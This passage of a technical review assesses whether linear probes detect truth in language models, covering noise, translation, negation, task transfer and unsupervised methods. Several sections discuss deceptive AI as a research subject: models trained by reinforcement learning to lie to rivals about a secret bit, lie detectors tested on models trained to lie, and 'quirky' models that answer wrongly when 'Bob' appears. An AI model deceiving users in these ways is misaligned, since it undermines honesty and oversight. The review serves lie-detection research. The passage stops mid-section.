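Haller and colleagues call these numbers standardised slopes, but many of them can't be. To standardise a slope b, one multiplies it by the standard deviation of the predictor and divides by that of the outcome. With a single predictor the result is the correlation between the two:

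β = b · s(perplexity) / s(AUROC) = r

A properly standardised slope equals the correlation, so it must lie between −1 and 1. The slopes of −1.53, −1.76 and −5.30 are all outside that range. Even a correct standardised slope wouldn't measure brittleness, because a correlation shows how closely the points follow a line, not how far the AUROC drops. A probe whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 in a perfectly straight line would get a slope of −1.

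The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The main text gives −0.43 for the linear probe on True-False and −0.46 for the neural network, while the appendix swaps the two values. The neural network's slope on MMLU is −1.76 in one passage and −0.53 in another. These may differ partly because the first uses questions from 11 topics and the second from all 57. Three of the 11 are history topics with very long questions, and all three have steep slopes.

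Scaling perplexity and AUROC once, across many models and datasets, and then fitting each line separately can produce slopes beyond −1. This is a guess about what Haller and colleagues did, but any shared unit of perplexity would distort the comparison between models. Noise that makes each token harder to predict multiplies perplexity. If it doubles perplexity from 10 to 20 in one model and from 40 to 80 in another, and both lose 0.2 of AUROC, the first model's slope is four times as steep although the damage is the same. Larger models usually start with lower perplexity, so this alone could make Llama 3.1 70B look brittle.

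The results by topic fit this suspicion. The five MMLU topics with the longest texts also have the five steepest slopes, and all five start with low perplexity. Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity and the steepest slope (−2.25) of all 57 topics. Haller and colleagues noticed that familiar topics often degraded faster and inferred that more training data on a topic might not make its representation more robust, but the scale of the graph could produce the same pattern.

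A flat slope is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the representation is very stable or that the probe never worked. The linear probe's slopes on Gemma-3 4B, for example, are zero to two decimal places on all four datasets. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because of this problem. Its AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered text, so it had little room to fall.

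AUROC did fall when Haller and colleagues distorted the text, but these problems mean that their ranking of models, datasets and topics by brittleness has little support.

### Translation and negation

If unfamiliar wording were the whole cause, changes that don't affect perplexity should not reduce accuracy. Negation barely changed perplexity and, as expected, refitted probes did as well as before, though P(True) got worse. Probes that are not refitted often fail on negated statements, so this failure seems to come from the probe's direction.

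The translation results don't fit this view. The French and Spanish versions had about the same perplexity as the English originals, but their AUROC fell by more than the trend for the other changes would predict. Ordinary French should be familiar to a model trained on plenty of it, so the view needs another explanation for this drop, perhaps that the model learned the fact mostly from English text and recalls it less reliably when the input is French.

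Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, found a much smaller loss. They tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims in eight languages. Each claim was either true or made false by swapping in a wrong name or object. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other seven languages. The models' own verdicts were worse, at 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the verdicts on Arabic claims were close to guessing, at 0.523, while a probe on the same model reached 0.871.

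Ahmad and colleagues also repaired part of the verdicts without retraining the models. For each language they found the rotation and shift that best mapped a claim's activations onto those of its English version, and applied it as the model ran. The rotation R solves

minimise ‖A R − B‖ subject to RᵀR = I

where the rows of A and B are the activations of matching claims in the two languages, with each language's mean subtracted. The fit uses no truth labels, though Ahmad and colleagues did use labels to choose the layers. With this correction the Arabic verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation and a shift preserve all distances between activations, so they can't add information about which claims are true. When Ahmad and colleagues scrambled the pairs, so that claims no longer matched their translations, verdicts across all models became worse than with no correction at all.

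So the activations for Arabic text encoded truth in a form that the model's output layer decoded poorly. This weakens P(True) as evidence of brittle knowledge, because a model can misjudge a statement even when its activations still separate true from false. The mismatch doesn't explain the refitted probes' drop in performance, because refitting can find a rotated direction.

The two experiments differ in other ways that might account for that loss. Ahmad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict and read the activation at the point where the model would answer. Haller and colleagues read the last token of a bare statement. They also chose the layer that worked best on the original English text and used it for every altered version, though it may not have been the best layer for French. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth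 directions depend strongly on the layer, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes both the directions and how well probes generalise.

Poor translations are a less likely explanation. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on TruthfulQA in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found machine translation good enough to extend the benchmark to other languages. The models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque, but the differences were smaller than expected.

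### Whether the noise destroys the fact

A refitted probe's failure on altered text suggests that the representation has degraded only if the text still states the same fact. Changing one letter can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but still labelled true. More often, random edits would leave a name that neither a person nor a model could recognise. The claim is then unclear, so the failure doesn't show that the model's knowledge is fragile.

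Models can partly correct damage of this kind. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons and attention heads that become active when the input contains typos and help to correct them internally, using the surrounding words. Short statements such as those in True-False have few surrounding words, so a model may be unable to correct five edits in one of them, whereas five edits in a long exam question would often be harmless.

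Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural. They say punctuation noise is unlikely in real use, and that they included it to make text unfamiliar. They would have preferred to rephrase statements in unusual but legitimate ways, which they found hard to automate without changing the meaning.

The Yoda results are better evidence for their view, because this change keeps the words and usually leaves the sentence readable. AUROC still fell as perplexity rose. But Yoda word order also changes which word comes last, and the probes read only the last token. In "Much to learn, you still have", that token belongs to a clause that would normally come first. The model might hold the same information about truth at a different token, which these probes don't read. Typos at the end of a statement raise a similar problem, since a typo disturbs the activation most at its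 own token, as David, Fomin and LeVi found.

P(True) fell as well, and reading the wrong token can't explain that, because P(True) is measured after a fixed question. But it measures the model's answer about whether the statement is true, which can fail for other reasons, as the Arabic results show. Haller and colleagues could have avoided both weaknesses by adding an unaltered question after each altered statement and fitting a probe there. Later experiments that did this found smaller losses.

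### Rewording that keeps the fact

The closest thing to a reply is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, from September 2026. It used 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in three styles, those of a patient, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and a casual internet post. The clinical notes and casual posts had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam text. The researchers fitted linear probes on textbook wording alone and read the activation at the end of a fixed question, "Is this answer medically correct?"

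Averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.775 on textbook wording and 0.095 lower on the other three styles. When a second language model, from a different developer, did the rewriting, the drop was 0.079. The probes were fixed, so these figures include any loss caused by a badly chosen direction. Haller and colleagues had removed that loss by refitting. The study concludes that the kind of brittleness they reported occurs with some changes but not with broad changes of style.

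That is a little generous. An AUROC of 0.775 is only 0.275 above guessing, so the probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. The researchers also used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style, which inflates the results. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of 0.080 to 0.160. The drops were larger for styles with higher perplexity, which supports Haller and colleagues.

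However, much of the loss came from the probe. When the researchers fitted it on an equal mix of all four styles, using the same number of facts, it regained 0.061 on the three unfamiliar styles, about two-thirds of the drop, and lost at most 0.03 on textbook wording. The activations for oddly worded text therefore still contained most of the information that the textbook probe had missed. The remaining gap is small enough to be consistent with a mild version of the brittleness view.

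Two other studies of rewording reach opposite results, and neither is a strong test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a probe on original answers and tested it on reworded answers to new questions, where it achieved an AUROC of 0.926. But the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "In other words" before the answer, a far milder change than any that Haller and colleagues tried.

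*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, in models trained to give wrong answers, an "honesty direction" fitted on TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC above 0.999 on data of the same kind but only 0.52 to 0.59, close to chance, on paraphrases of held-out questions. Replacing single words lowered the AUROC about as much as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back. If unfamiliar wording were the cause, replacing single words should have had a smaller effect. The direction may instead have been tied to features of the original question set. The direction was also fixed, so its failure can't show that the models had lost the information.

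The content of a claim may matter separately from its wording. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) relabelled some statements that are neither true nor false as true, refitted their probes on 21 models, and counted how many true statements the new probes rejected. Statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, generally changed the models' judgements more than statements about well-known fictional places like Bikini Bottom. The difference was clearest when the researchers put the statements in the prompt and questioned the models directly. Like the work of Haller and colleagues, this links familiarity to stability, but it does not show how typos or word order affect the models' judgements.

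### Whether larger models are more brittle

Haller and colleagues suggest that the representation of truth may become less robust as models get larger. Their evidence is one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which has a slope of −1.53 on True-False, compared with −0.43 for the 8B version. Besides the problem with units, a probe on a larger model can fit noise more easily, because the activation vectors are longer, the number of examples is the same, and Haller and colleagues did not penalize large weights. This would lower the probe's score on the held-out statements. The OLMo-2 models show almost no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters. P(True) shows the opposite trend on True-False, with slopes of −0.71 for the 3B Llama model, −0.64 for the 8B and −0.37 for the 70B.

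Other studies mostly link size or capability with greater robustness. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the verdicts of the two smallest models were 0.116 and 0.130 worse outside English, while the gap was at most 0.014 for the three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which covered models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, found that the smaller ones separated true from false less clearly and suggests that this separation may sharpen with scale.

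The medical probe results don't consistently favor larger or smaller models. The loss on rewritten questions was smallest for the 2-billion-parameter model, at 0.064, and largest for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.126. But on 84 unedited questions from a public health forum, the two larger models scored 0.695 and 0.680, while the two smaller ones scored 0.606 and 0.542. All of these models are far smaller than current frontier systems, and nobody has repeated the refitted test of typos and word order on a frontier system.

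## The view that truth is encoded but the probe was fitted on ambiguous examples

Marks and Tegmark instead argue that a large enough model does encode truth along a consistent direction, and that a probe misses that direction when some other cue fits the training labels equally well. This account explains the failures on negated statements very well, but it explains failures less well when the task changes, for instance from recalling facts to solving maths problems.

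### Evidence that models encode truth

Marks and Tegmark wrote datasets that each had one topic and one sentence template, so that little besides truth varied within them. One contained comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another contained translations of Spanish words. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the translations with over 95% accuracy. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so trigger words can't explain that accuracy.

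A probe might still be detecting how likely a piece of text is, since language models learn to predict text. To check this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on some truth datasets but worse than chance on others, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Negated translations are an extreme case, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability.

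They also tested whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements, the effect is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

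An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85. The logistic-regression direction from the same data had an effect of 0.33, although the two probes were about equally accurate. Similarly accurate probes can therefore have directions that differ greatly in how much they affect the model's answers.

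The intervention evidence doesn't separate truth from probability, though. A difference-of-means direction fitted on likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark ran every intervention on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so making a statement seem more likely could also have pushed the model towards TRUE. Repeating the test on negated translations would separate the two. Because the statements are simple and uncontroversial, the interventions also can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

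A model could plausibly learn such a direction because it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Whether the text so far was true was therefore useful for predicting what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later separated true from false statements linearly. Real training data is far messier, but they found a similar pattern in pretrained models.

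### Probes that reverse on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes were small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's, applied to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Accuracy was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer, on statements about science, a topic left out of the fitting data. It fell to 37 to 41% on negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

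About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe with no information would have scored about 50%. A score well below that means the probes were detecting a feature that is negatively correlated with truth in negated statements. Close association between terms is such a feature, because "earth" and "sun" are still closely associated when "not" makes the sentence false.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the fitting data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53–60%, and they concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the fitting data still contained about 16,000 affirmative statements, so a rule that ignored negation would have got nearly all the labels right. They also reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so we can't tell whether the new probes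 ranked the statements badly or just needed a different threshold for sentences with "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

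The equation implies when a probe will reverse. If a difference-of-means probe sees only affirmative statements, its direction is w = 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the average true activation differs from the average false one by 2(t_G − t_P), so the average scores differ by

w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

When t_P is longer than t_G, this number is negative, and true negated statements score lower than false ones. When they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones on average. Fitting on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels out of both class means and leaves w = 2t_G.

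On LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. After removing differences between topics and averaging the statements in each class, Bürger and colleagues found that two directions accounted for over 60% of the remaining variation. The same two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations, so most of that variation is unrelated to truth.

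Bürger and colleagues found no important third direction when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". But when they deleted the first two directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own cues that correlate with truth, and a probe fitted on one topic may use them.

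Their results also show that testing a probe on familiar kinds of statements reveals little about how well it works on other text. They built a probe that scores each statement along t_G and adjusts the threshold for negation. On unseen topics, it was 93.9% accurate and logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. They then tested both on replies that LLaMA3-8B had written in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the new probe was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression was 79% accurate. The test was small, and one of the researchers labelled the replies by hand. Each scenario had a version with a motive to lie and one without, so the prompts behind the lies and the truthful replies often differed too.

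### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructs a case where the fitting data can't distinguish truth from another label. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. A truth probe and a probe for the answer the model is supposed to give would behave as follows.

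| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Score from a truth probe | Score from a prescribed-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

If the researcher fits the probe on ally trials only, the two labels are identical, so fitting to either one gives the same w and b. More ally trials can't show what the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Fitting on rival trials only has the same problem with the sign reversed, because the two labels are always opposite.

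On rival trials, the ally-fitted probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, so an AUROC of 0.1 for truth means an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who sees only the AUROC for truth might conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu separated the labels by fitting on ally and rival trials together. The prompts also assigned new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write. Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning to play this game, lied to rivals every time. At its last layer, the ally-fitted probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs, while the probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three. Results were similar for four other models trained to lie reliably, where the ally-fitted probe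 scored at most 0.056 and the probe fitted on both scored 1.000.

The mixed probe also saw about twice as many examples, and half of them were rival trials with truth labels, which a developer may not have for a model not yet caught lying. So the comparison shows that truth was still linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The perfect score may also be less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt stated the bit and the probe could have read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. With Gemma-2-9B now following an instruction to deceive, a mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so simple copying probably doesn't explain the result in the harder version. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on two of the four question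 templates and tested it on the other two, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.87 and 0.96, and no model trained by reinforcement learning learned to deceive reliably in the harder version.

Ambiguity also doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. Two models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, yet their ally-fitted probes still ranked the truth well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have published. The experiment shows that an AUROC below 0.5 isn't enough to conclude that a model no longer encodes the truth.

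Refitting can introduce this ambiguity too. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts about deceiving rivals, and fitted a new probe on each prompt's ally trials. AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the lowest made it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a fixed probe, fitted on ally trials under a fifteenth prompt, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials of all 14 prompts. For one prompt, the fixed and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080 respectively. A refitted probe's low score is therefore weak evidence of a damaged representation if the new fitting data don't separate truth from other features that could explain the labels.

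### Different tasks and logical forms

The strongest evidence against a shared truth direction comes from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Three language models of up to 8 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and logistic-regression probes learned to predict that judgement from the answering model's activations.

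Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets and poorly between most other pairs. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That description is loose, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

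Probes can also differ this much when truth has the same direction in both tasks. Suppose one task produces activations (t + f, f, 0) and another produces (t + g, 0, g), where t is truth and f and g are irrelevant features that vary widely. Logistic regression cancels the irrelevant feature in each task, so it approaches (1, −1, 0) on the first and (1, 0, −1) on the second. The cosine between these directions is 0.5. The first probe does badly on the second task because its score there is t + g. A probe fitted on both tasks could cancel both features, but a new irrelevant feature in a third task could still mislead it.

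Much of what Azizian and colleagues found fits this pattern. Probes fitted on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on it directly, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes matched that dedicated probe. Including the seventh dataset in the fit brought performance close to the dedicated probe's. However, one result does not fit the pattern, because adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as fitting one probe on all the datasets. In the invented example, the sum would score 2t + f on the first task and 2t + g on the second, which leaves half of the interference in place. The directions may really be separate, as Azizian and colleagues argue.

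*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even less overlap. It compared directions obtained by contrasting correct and incorrect answers to school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31. In three of the models, every cosine was within 0.16 of zero, including the one for the two sets of science questions. A direction found by contrasting averages doesn't tilt to cancel irrelevant features, so interference is a weaker explanation here.

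Still, Azizian and colleagues label examples by whether the model's own answer was right, which Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude from their definition of truth. A model that answers wrongly may have no internal sign that the answer is false. The probe would then have to rely on signs that a mistake is likely, such as uncertainty or a hard question, and those could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia. So a model could have separate directions for correctness and still have a shared direction for the truth of simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes fitted on simple statements did transfer to answers from MMLU and TriviaQA, though both benchmarks, like the statements, mostly test factual knowledge.

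The distinction may matter less to someone using a probe than the failure itself. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit how often a probe accepted wrong answers on an unseen task. Their most cautious method lowered the average rate from 34% to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also tested whether probes fitted on affirmative statements work on negated statements about the same topic, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on five, or all six in its chat version. The paper argues that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes.

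Their test doesn't establish that, because affirmative statements alone don't separate the general truth direction, t_G, from t_P. Under Bürger and colleagues' equation, a failure could occur just because t_P is longer than t_G. Stronger models might do better because their t_G is longer, even if weaker models also have one. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

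When the researchers fitted probes on affirmative and negated statements together, the probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" on Llama-3.1-8B, though they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics. As a control, the researchers fitted probes on a copy of the model with random weights. These reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the separation by themselves.

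### What a truth probe should have to show

Passing a test on familiar data is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. The fitting data, or at least the test data, must include cases where truth disagrees with each likely substitute, such as close association, text probability and the expected answer. Negated statements separate truth from association, and rival trials separate it from the expected answer. No finite dataset rules out every substitute, so passing such tests narrows down what a probe detects without proving that it detects truth.

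The labels should also match what the model knows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that researchers label statements by what humans know, although the model may never have learned the fact. A model that knows nothing about Bissau can't be expected to represent "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, so a probe that gets the statement wrong may be accurately reflecting the model's ignorance.

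They also object to forcing every statement into one of two classes. Their datasets include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which an ordinary probe must score as true or false. Across 16 models, they found that the directions for true and false were not simply opposites, and that statements about invented things had a distinct signal. They searched all the tokens for that signal because the last token may not carry it.

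Tests of lie detection need a similar check on what the model believes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models trained to lie for such experiments often fail this check, which makes a detector's results hard to interpret, whether good or bad. It built 13 models whose hidden beliefs it could verify in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities still did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Anthropic describes one hypothesis, that detectors learn the wrong features because researchers fit them on lies the models didn't write themselves.

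### Telling an ambiguous fit from a brittle representation

An AUROC well below chance suggests that the problem lies in the data used to fit the probe. If the model's representation of truth broke down, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5. If it falls to 0.006 instead, the activations must still contain information that tracks the truth, and the probe must be using it backwards. A fall from 0.95 to 0.7 is harder to interpret, because either lost information or interference from an irrelevant feature could cause it.

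If ambiguous fitting causes the errors, they should occur wherever truth and its substitute disagree, even in plain, familiar English. If brittleness causes them, they should occur when the wording is unusual, even if the substitute still agrees with the truth. Negation supports the first explanation, since it hardly changes perplexity but reverses the predictions of fixed probes, while refitted probes still work. Haller and colleagues found that probes did worse on text with typos and odd word order, which supports the second. Their refitted probes could use any cue that matched the labels in the altered text, so ambiguity can't explain why those probes did worse on more text of the same kind.

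Most texts would probably show some of both effects, and three probes on the same model could measure them. The first would be fitted on ordinary affirmative statements, the second on a balanced mix of topics, negations and writing styles, and the third on the altered text, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. All three would need the same number of examples and the same test statements, written in a style absent from the second probe's fitting data. Any improvement of the second probe over the first would show how much of the loss better fitting data can repair. If the third probe still did worse than its counterpart on unaltered text, the remaining loss would lie in the activations, provided that the altered statements still expressed the same facts. The medical rewording experiment comes closest to this design, and a mix of styles recovered about two-thirds of the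 loss. But that mix included the styles used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied fitting data would protect a probe against styles missing from that data.

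## Whether added context misleads the probe or changes what the model believes

A probe's truth score for a statement can also change when only the surrounding text changes. This may be an error, or the probe may have correctly detected a change in what the model believes. The answer depends on what the probe is meant to track, which researchers don't always specify.

### Three possible targets

Whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true of the world doesn't depend on the sentences placed before it in the prompt.

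A prompt may contain evidence, so it can change what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as a live hypothesis that language models represent whether certain sentences are true and that these representations help guide what they write. "Belief" here means only a representation of this kind. A lie detector has to track the model's beliefs, because an honest mistake isn't a lie, whereas a fact-checker has to track what is actually true.

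The current text treats a statement as true if it holds within a story, a game or a role, whether or not the model believes it. The table shows the score an ideal probe for each target would give the last statement in some invented prompts.

| Prompt | Truth in the world | Model's belief | What the text treats as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a Moon made of cheese, then "The Moon is made of cheese" | Low | Low | High |
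| A convincing but false report of an election, then "Ms Okafor is the mayor" | Low | Probably high | High |
| A remark about bananas, then "Paris is in France" | High | High | High |

Whether added text preserves the label therefore depends on the probe's target. A high score after the cheese story is an error if the target is truth in the world, but correct if the target is what the text treats as true. A large shift caused by the remark about bananas would be an error for all three targets.

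When researchers placed supporting and contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before a hypothesis, the probes' truth scores generally responded to the context, but they often changed even when the added sentence should have had no effect on whether the hypothesis was true.

### Wrong answers placed next to a question

Some of the earliest tests of added text used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed in 2022. CCS fits a linear probe without truth labels. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives the two versions, CCS minimises the sum over all questions of

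[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers still need some labelled answers to decide which end of the scale means "true".

In a later experiment, researchers fitted CCS probes on ordinary questions and tested them on the same kinds of questions with added text. In two versions, they added "What is the incorrect answer?" either before or after the question. In the other two, the added sentence came before the question, began with "One of the following choices is", and mentioned one of the answers, right or wrong.

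When the request for an incorrect answer was placed first, the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 85% to 27%, while the CCS probe's accuracy only fell from 81% to 80%. The model was mostly following the instruction, but the researchers graded its answers against the correct ones. They suggest that CCS could detect falsehoods because its accuracy held up. The probe disagreed with the model on 70% of these questions and was right in 86% of those cases. On the unaltered questions, where the model's errors were ordinary mistakes, the probe was right in only 51% of disagreements, which is no better than guessing. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question more generally whether a disagreement between a probe and a model's output shows that the model is lying.

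The results were much worse on DeBERTa, another language model. Mentioning the wrong answer before the question pushed accuracy below 31% for CCS, a supervised probe and the model's own answers. The added sentence is true, because the wrong answer is one of the choices, but it gives no reason to prefer that answer. Scores this far below chance mean the probes tended to favour whichever answer the prompt had mentioned.

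The sentence may not have changed the model's belief, even though the model's own answers failed too. The average accuracy of 100 probes with random weights also fell below 31%. Repeating a word probably changes the activations along many directions at once, which would explain all of these failures.

### Distracting features in the fitting data

CCS also has the more basic problem that nothing in its loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² and the second becomes min(h, 1 − h)², so both are zero. The probe then answers "yes" to exactly the questions that have the feature.

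The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that the fitting procedure will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested several features on film reviews, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe was meant to classify each review as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then fitted CCS from 50 random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy. Two other unsupervised methods, which look for the largest differences or clusters in the activations, also found the random word.

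They then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that this probe, which looks like it detects what the text treats as true, may only detect whether the two opinion words in the prompt match. If Alice says "positive", the "positive" ending matches and the "negative" ending doesn't. A detector of matching words therefore gives one high and one low probability, as CCS requires, and its answer is always Alice's.

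In a subtler version, the prompt gave no opinion on the text being classified. Its examples showed Alice answering correctly except when a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would be expected to give, though they classified other topics well. Detecting matching words can't explain this, because the prompt didn't include Alice's answers for the new texts. However, the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

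Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression with truth labels worked well in all their experiments. The activations therefore still contained the correct answer, and the unsupervised probes had learned a more prominent feature. As in Jayabahu's ally trials, the fitting did not specify which feature the probe should follow. The distracting text was also in the fitting data, so these experiments show what a new probe learns, not how added text affects a probe that already works.

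### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Researchers can also contrast a character's answers with the truth by training a model to give both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. Each answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt but makes a systematic error if "Bob" appears. On the addition dataset, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

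They fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer coincide, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ. In the middle layers the probes mostly kept tracking the truth, while in later layers they sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe kept 95% of its best advantage over guessing on familiar data. They measured success as

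share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

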